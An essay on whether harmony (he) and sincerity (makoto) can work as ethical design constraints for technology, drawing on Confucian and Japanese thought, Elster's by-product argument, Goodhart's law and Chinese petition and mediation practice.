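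The argument is much more damaging to schemes that add up scores. Meritown's officials deducted as many points for family abuse as they added for 300 hours of volunteering, but nobody had shown that each point represented the same amount of anything. The Harmony Index, which combines four kinds of relations into one score, has the same problem.

### Who speaks for a tradition?

Turn2us could easily identify the people its definition would affect, but it is less obvious whom to invite when the concept is *he* or *makoto*. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) asks what gives machine-learning researchers the authority to interpret other people's values, and wants to return this authority to the communities concerned. Schmer-Galunder is an anthropologist and admits that anthropology has a poor record of interpreting other people. Early anthropologists often worked for colonial governments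 and sorted people into categories those people had not chosen.

But communities disagree about their own traditions. Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the most influential writers of nineteenth-century Japan, blamed the country's "obvious shortcomings" on an education rooted in Chinese philosophy. He opened one of his books by stating that Heaven does not create one person above or below another. McStay also describes earlier Japanese critics, including the Ancient Learning movement, which rejected the official version of Confucianism. Yamaga Sokō, the samurai scholar who wrote about *makoto*, was one of the movement's founders.

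Around 1919, intellectuals in China's May Fourth movement attacked Confucianism for holding back women and the young. Wang and colleagues note that some of them later tried to reconcile Confucianism with Western ideas. The charge that harmony favours hierarchy therefore can't be dismissed as just a foreign misunderstanding.

A designer who asks what "the Japanese" think about sincerity will also miss how much people mix traditions. McStay cites a 2018 government survey in which 69.0 per cent of the population practised Shinto and 66.7 per cent Buddhism, so at least 35.7 per cent practised both. He warns against treating Japanese values as a single system, though his own four "spices" are inevitably a selection. He draws on both Fukuzawa and Watsuji Tetsurō, who located ethics in the relations between people. A designer who read only Watsuji would form a very different picture of Japan from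 one who read only Fukuzawa.

Scholars are the right people to ask what *he* means in the *Analects*, and they can say with some confidence that it doesn't mean agreeing with the boss. But this gives them no special authority over how a furniture company in Shandong should run its meetings. The people who attend the meetings have a better claim to decide that, because they will have to live with the rules. That includes anyone who dislikes Confucius, and someone like Fukuzawa even if he wants to throw the concept out.

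The organisers of a working group can't include everyone. If they invite only elders, officials or professors of philosophy, they will mostly hear from people who have done well under the tradition. They should make a particular effort to find those who usually give way, such as junior staff, daughters-in-law and lodgers.

### The same norm for different reasons

Perhaps people from different traditions can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. McStay reports Morita's view that universal human rights are compatible with Asian values, but that each region must justify them in its own terms. Morita hopes dialogue will then produce an "overlapping consensus" on the norms. The philosopher Soraj Hongladarom similarly argues that people can follow the same ethical norms for different cultural reasons.

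A Confucian, a liberal and a follower of Metz's African ethics could all vote to abolish the penalty for petitioning in Meritown, each for a different reason. The Confucian could object that a ruler needs ministers who say when a plan is wrong, the liberal that people have a right to complain, and the follower of Metz that the penalty divides the officials from everyone else.

Pak-Hang Wong and, separately, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues worry that sharing norms isn't enough if people justify them differently. One reason for concern is that people use their justifications to extend a norm to new cases. Suppose the same three people agree that a manager must hear everyone's objections before making a decision, but the manager has already checked a plan so thoroughly that no objection could improve it. The Confucian, who valued objections only because they improve plans, no longer has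 a reason to want them heard. The liberal still does, because staff have a right to speak, and so does the follower of Metz, because being heard makes them part of a "we". If the company lets staff object anonymously instead, the Confucian may be satisfied while the follower of Metz isn't.

Agreement can also mean little because the norm is vague. Almost anybody could accept the six requirements of the harmonious society, but that did not protect the blogger. The rule "Nobody loses points for petitioning" is much narrower, though officials would find it harder to reinterpret.

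McStay concedes that a consensus of this kind may be a bit of a bodge, but prefers it to no consensus or a fight over whose beliefs should win. He is probably right, as long as people expect some disagreements to return. The three could write their different reasons next to the rule about objections. If someone then proposed making objections anonymous, the three would already know who was likely to be unhappy and why.

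## Should harmony and sincerity be treated as design constraints at all?

Even if the Confucian, the liberal and the follower of Metz agreed on complete specifications of harmony and sincerity, they would still have to decide how to use them. A design constraint rules out every option that fails it, and there are serious objections to treating harmony or sincerity this way.

### One considerate car

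Harmony is a property of relationships, while a constraint usually applies to one person's conduct or one company's product. A designer can therefore meet the constraint without producing harmony if other people don't cooperate. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, cites an example from a book by Daniel Bell and Pei Wang in which a considerate driver has a self-driving car that gives way to others, while reckless drivers have cars that don't. Bell and Wang expect her to find this unfair and start behaving worse.

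Suppose giving way takes ten seconds, and her car meets another at a narrow gap 20 times a day. When two considerate cars meet, each gives way half the time. If every car is considerate, she waits 100 seconds a day. If only 2 of the 20 are, her car gives way to one of those and all 18 others, and she waits 190 seconds.

Bell and Wang answer that deference should be reciprocal, and Zhu suggests making it the default in every car, which a regulator can do but a single driver can't. The objection is therefore strong against a constraint on one party but much weaker against a constraint on everyone in the relation. Such a constraint can remove an obstacle to harmony without guaranteeing harmony, since drivers whose cars give way because the law requires it may still dislike each other.

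A designer may also have to consider relationships that the product isn't part of. Bell and Wang imagine a cute robot that takes over all the care of elderly parents, who come to care more about the robot than about their children. Although the robot and the parents get on perfectly, Bell and Wang would restrict it because of its effect on the relationship between the parents and their children.

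### Trying to be sincere

Some states of mind come about only as by-products of doing something else, because trying to produce them prevents them. Elster's *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (1983) gives spontaneity as an example. Elsewhere Elster includes sincerity. In his view, a writer who hopes posterity will remember his diary for its unrivalled sincerity is as confused as someone who wants to be famous as an anonymous donor.

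If he is right, there is a simple argument against making sincerity a constraint:

1. People can reliably meet a constraint only if they can aim at meeting it.
2. Someone who aims at being sincere thereby fails to be sincere.
3. So people can't reliably meet a constraint of sincerity.

Early Chinese writers worried about something similar. In 1993, texts written on bamboo strips were found in a tomb at Guodian, in Hubei, where they had been buried since about 300 BCE. One says that people who try to be filial aren't truly filial, but also that "You cannot try, but you also cannot not try". Slingerland (2008), in *The Problem of Moral Spontaneity in the Guodian Corpus*, explains why this mattered for politics. The texts favour rule by virtue over rule by punishment, and subjects were supposed to notice when a ruler's virtue was fake. Children love their parents without trying, but a minister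 chooses his lord and can leave him, so ministers had to acquire a loyalty that eventually felt as natural as love for a parent.

The philosopher David Nivison called the difficulty the paradox of virtue, and P. J. Ivanhoe named its two parts. The motivational aspect is that people who pursue virtue for its benefits don't get it, because a virtuous person loves virtue for its own sake. The resource aspect is that people can't acquire virtue unless they already have some appreciation of it.

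Skills such as playing the piano don't raise this problem. In *Effortless Action*, Slingerland (2000) points out that a bored pupil can practise chords until she plays well, and that nobody could fault a moving performance on learning that the pianist was thinking about lunch. But a man who gives money to the poor for a tax break isn't generous. Confucius used the name "village worthies" for people who keep up all the outward forms of virtue without the feelings, and he thought them thieves of virtue.

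Mencius answered that people already have the beginnings of virtue and need only let them grow, but then it is hard to explain why so few people are good. Xunzi relied on long training in ritual and the classics, which makes it hard to explain why anyone without a taste for virtue would start. Slingerland finds neither answer fully satisfying. Ivanhoe thinks the paradox is only a riddle that people easily solve in practice. Chris Fraser thinks that someone who wants to be just needs only to perform just acts until they become a habit. That seems right, but it doesn't help with people who don't already want to be just.

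The best reply to the argument against a constraint is that step 2 is false on several conceptions of sincerity. A witness can try to say only what she believes, check each sentence before she says it, and succeed. A borrower can aim to keep his promise. Eriksson distinguishes sincerity as spontaneity from sincerity as presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be, and effort spoils only the first. The argument has more force against requiring *makoto*, because an employee who acts wholeheartedly to pass an inspection is seeking a private advantage.

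A person can also aim at sincerity in others. A hospital that stops punishing nurses for reporting their mistakes removes a reason to lie. The nurses who then report mistakes are thinking about their patients, not trying to be sincere. People can use indirect methods on themselves too, and Elster gives a section of *Sour Grapes* to "technologies for self-management". The Guodian texts favour music as an indirect method. Designers can therefore reasonably forbid lying, but they should make room for sincerity of character rather than require it.

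### Fewer recorded disagreements

A useful measure can fail once people have a reason to change the score. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

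Suppose a firm wants harmonious teams. Its happiest teams record the fewest disagreements, so it offers a bonus to any team that halves the number it records. One team has 40 disagreements a quarter and records 30 of them.

| | Disagreements | Recorded | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| The team removes the causes of half its disagreements | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| The manager sighs whenever someone asks for the form | 40 | 15 | 25 |

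Both methods earn the bonus. If removing the cause of a disagreement takes three hours, the honest method takes 60 hours, while sighing takes almost none. Sighing also makes the team worse off, because 25 disagreements now go unheard instead of 10. Even the honest method would eventually go too far if the bonus kept growing, since a team with no disagreements might be a team of people like Ju.

Mathematicians have studied when this happens. *G* stands for the goal, *M* for the measure and ξ for the gap between them:

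> *G* = *M* + ξ

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps are, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution. Suppose true harmony runs from 0 to 10, and teams can add to their scores by hiding disagreements. If hiding adds at most 1 point, a team that scores 10 has a true harmony of at least 9. If hiding can add up to 30 points, a team that scores 30 has gained at least 20 of them by hiding, and its true harmony could be anything from 0 to 10.

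According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tail of the gap becomes heavier relative to that of the goal, pushing the measure higher first becomes useless and then harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these the weak and strong forms of the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which the measure stops tracking the goal but the goal keeps improving. In the firm, the scores would no longer show which of the best teams was more harmonious, but chasing the bonus would still be making the teams more harmonious.

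Some measures of harmony may therefore still work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about proxies in general, and recommends testing them under the pressures they will face. The firm could offer the bonus to three teams for a quarter and compare their records with confidential interviews.

A constraint also puts less pressure on a measure than an objective does. If the firm only required teams to record no more than 25 disagreements, this team would have to hide 5, and a team with 20 would have no reason to hide any. This protection depends on the limit, though, and a limit close to zero can be worse than a bonus.

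China's system for grading local officials on petitions came close to such a limit. Regions with more petitions got lower grades, and SHINE's *Make your plea* reports that many authorities responded by stifling petitioners, often detaining them illegally in shabby hostels known as "black jails". According to Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, a single complaint in Beijing could seriously damage a local official's career, so officials often put more effort into controlling petitioners than settling their disputes. The South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* reports that the petitions bureau eventually stopped compiling its monthly ranking.

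Chinese courts responded more mildly to targets for mediation, in which a judge helps the parties settle instead of deciding the case. *Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018), based on long fieldwork at a court in central China, found that the court raised its reported mediation rate strategically, using as much discretion as the incentives allowed. A higher rate is therefore weak evidence that more people have reconciled.

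### Who has to give way

People at the top of an organisation can usually get what they want without starting an argument, while people lower down may have to start one just to be heard. A constraint against conflict therefore mainly restricts the people with the least power.

Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, thinks that writers who recommend Confucian ethics to engineers have not dealt adequately with four problems:

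- whether it is applicable to technology overall
- the ethical issues that arise for collectives
- technology companies' overconfidence in their own knowledge
- the danger that Confucian virtue ethics would increase that overconfidence

To illustrate the last two, suppose a company's engineers believe they can tell from people's messages who is lonely. If they also come to see themselves as exemplary people with a duty to guide others, they may read more messages and have fewer doubts about doing so. Bay fears that such problems could strengthen hierarchies, widen inequities, increase the collection of personal data and harm democracy. Bay doesn't reject Confucian ethics but wants these problems addressed before anyone bases guidelines or regulations on it.

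Zhu reports Higgins's related worry that an ethics of social roles may reinforce oppressive roles, especially for sexual minorities and others who perform their roles in unusual ways. Zhu also mentions apps that show a partner's location, which a caring husband might use to check that his wife is safe and a controlling husband could use to coerce her.

Defenders of *he* can reply that Yan Ying made dissent a duty. This answers the charge that harmony means silence well, but it only partly answers the charge about hierarchy, since the minister advises and the duke decides. *Why I Think a Confucian and Aristotelian Turn Is Impossible*, an essay in 3:16 AM, argues that hierarchy is essential to *ren* (benevolence) as the early Confucians understood it. Removing the hierarchy to suit a democracy produces a different virtue with the same name. The same might be true of *he*. Designers could accept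 that, because they need a good standard more than an ancient one, but they would have to defend the new standard on its merits and not on the authority of the *Analects*.

Mediation in the Chinese countryside shows that the same practice can protect weak people or control them. In The China Story's *Harmony as Paternalism*, a researcher describes having welcomed mediation because it gave poor peasant families and minority communities some security and justice. Later fieldwork suggested that this aim was being displaced by a campaign against the variety of values in rural society, including those put forward by female village leaders and minority entrepreneurs.

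Bell accepts that moral standards from outside a role must limit what the role can require. This is probably the best reply to the hierarchy objection, but it means harmony can't be the only constraint.

### Does justice have to come first?

A builder owes a labourer 10,000 yuan in wages. A mediator persuades them to settle for 6,000, and they shake hands. If harmony requires only that the two are reconciled, it favours a settlement that costs the labourer 4,000 yuan. If it requires that each gets what is due, the mediator must first use a theory of justice to work out what that is, and that theory largely determines the settlement before harmony is considered.

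Chinese judges have faced this choice in practice. According to *An Uphill Battle*, Wang Shengjun, president of the Supreme People's Court from 2008 to 2013, turned the courts into state-funded mediation centres in the name of the "harmonious society". The legal scholar Carl Minzner warns in WashU's *Growing unrest leads Chinese authorities to turn against formal law* that this turn away from formal law puts the parties' rights at risk.

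On D'Ambrosio's reading, Li Zehou's claim that harmony is higher than justice does not support the mediator, because Li also holds that justice is the foundation and that people can build harmony only once justice is in place. For Li, justice is mainly a matter of rational principles that apply to individuals in the abstract. Harmony combines reason with emotion and takes account of the particular relationship between people, so it is higher partly because it includes more.

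This fits his theory of two kinds of morality. Social morality covers justice, rights and the other public norms that a modern society needs. What he calls religious morality covers personal convictions and ideas of the good life, and it can supplement and guide social morality. On this reading, the labourer is owed the full 10,000 yuan. Harmony matters when the builder, whose business has nearly failed, asks for three months to pay, and the labourer agrees because they have worked together for ten years.

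Li Zehou allows exceptions to the foundation. He thinks that in war, or under a terrorist threat, it may be right to torture or sacrifice one person to save many. Designers who want to rule this out need a stricter ordering than his.

Other Confucian scholars tie fairness more closely to harmony, or put fairness first. Erin Cline argues that the *Analects* values fairness even where it disturbs harmony, citing Confucius's decision to marry his daughter to a man with a criminal conviction despite the stigma (5.1). D'Ambrosio replies on Li Zehou's behalf that the passage only warns against judging people hastily, and that going along with the majority isn't harmony. Cline also suggests that a majority that sacrifices one person to keep the peace isn't really in harmony. Chenyang Li similarly holds that a harmonious society is a just one. Jiyuan Yu, reviewing Chenyang Li's book, concludes that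 the key question for both Plato and the Confucians is what each person is due.

D'Ambrosio would rather use harmony and justice to correct each other than rank one strictly above the other, and he warns that caring only about harmony can lead to corruption or unfairness. He quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel on loving families, where people rarely claim their fair share and may not mind getting less. This is attractive in a family, but a labourer who doesn't claim his share may be afraid of losing his job. Between people of unequal power, it seems safer to secure justice first, even though harmony then guides fewer decisions.

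### Guidance without binding rules

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare eight AI principles from a Chinese national committee, which begin with "harmony and friendship", with seven requirements from an expert group set up by the European Union. They find that the Chinese principles guide developers towards what is good for society, while the European ones mostly protect individuals from known harms. They write that harmony "leaves little room for constraining rules", apart from a stern warning about the illegal use of personal data.

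The wording also differs. The European document says AI must be fair and transparent, while the Chinese one asks developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible" and to keep improving transparency. Gal, writing for the British foundation Nesta, similarly found that harmony had a special place in Chinese discussions of AI ethics but did not yet play a more practical role.

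This is weaker evidence against harmony than it seems. The Chinese committee also used soft wording for fairness and transparency, and that doesn't mean fairness can't be a constraint. Fung and Etienne note that China has strict laws on personal data, even though the principles mention only "respect" for privacy. The committee may have chosen soft wording because of the kind of document it was writing. China's later, binding rules for chatbots suggest that harmony becomes enforceable mainly when someone turns it into prohibitions. Fung and Etienne recommend adopting the Chinese and European principles together, because developers need guidance on what to build as well as what to avoid.

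### Four weaker uses

Designers who accept some of these objections could still use harmony and sincerity in more modest ways. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each use avoids each objection.

| Use | One party can't secure it | Trying prevents it | People game the measure | It protects hierarchy | It conflicts with justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out clear violations | Escapes | Escapes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
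| Require a process | Partly | Escapes | Partly | Partly | Doesn't escape |
| Choose among options that rights permit | Escapes | Escapes | Partly | Partly | Mostly escapes |
| Keep it as an ideal | Escapes | Partly | Escapes if nobody rewards a score | Doesn't escape | Doesn't escape |

**Ruling out clear violations.** The firm could forbid staff from punishing a colleague for recording a disagreement, and from telling customers anything the staff believe is false. Each person can choose to obey these rules whatever others do. People may still hide violations, and the powerful may write the list of violations. If it includes "contradicting a manager in front of clients", it protects hierarchy and may stop someone from correcting an injustice. A team whose members barely speak to each other would comply, so these rules set only a minimum.

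**Requiring a process.** Before each major decision, the firm could ask someone other than the manager to write down the best objection, and require the manager to answer it in writing. This doesn't depend on what either of them feels, but both must take part in earnest, and a manager who replies "Noted" every time isn't doing so. The process lets junior staff raise objections but doesn't give them a vote, and people can follow it perfectly and still reach an unjust decision.

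Harmony can be used to choose among the options that rights permit. Suppose a hospital ward has three possible rotas, and the nurses' contract guarantees 11 hours' rest between shifts. The rota that scores 9 out of 10 for harmony gives the most junior nurse only 8 hours, which she has agreed to without complaint. The ward rejects it and chooses between the other two, which score 7 and 4. If someone dishonestly raises the 4 to an 8, the ward will pick the worse rota, but the right to rest limits the damage because every nurse will still get 11 hours.

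Legal rights can't protect people where the law doesn't grant them. If the law allows Tess to evict Ruth by Friday, the permitted options may include an arrangement that rests on Ruth's fear. Some injustices also violate nobody's legal rights. Using harmony to choose among the permitted options comes closest to D'Ambrosio's reading of Li Zehou, in which justice is the foundation and harmony guides the remaining choices.

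**Keeping the value as an ideal.** In an article for Georgetown University's Berkley Center, Bell asks how the Confucian ideal of humane and harmonious relations might inform the design of AI. He suggests that Confucians would welcome self-driving cars because people could spend the journey talking to those they love. The ideal can't be a constraint here, since it would be absurd to reject a car because its owner slept instead, but it gives engineers a reason to make the cabin quiet enough for a video call. Treating a value as an ideal is also the use most vulnerable to Elster's argument, since his diarist's mistake was to make sincerity his ideal. And because people weigh an ideal against other things, a large enough gain in harmony could outweigh the labourer's wages.

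Sincerity, at least in the sense of not lying, works best as a ban on clear violations, because people can obey the ban deliberately and most lies are also unfair to someone. Harmony seems most useful for choosing among options that violate no one's rights, after some clear violations have been ruled out. The firm could start by cancelling its bonus and protecting anyone who records a disagreement. It should then expect recorded disagreements to rise for a while, as people begin to report the 25 they had kept to themselves.
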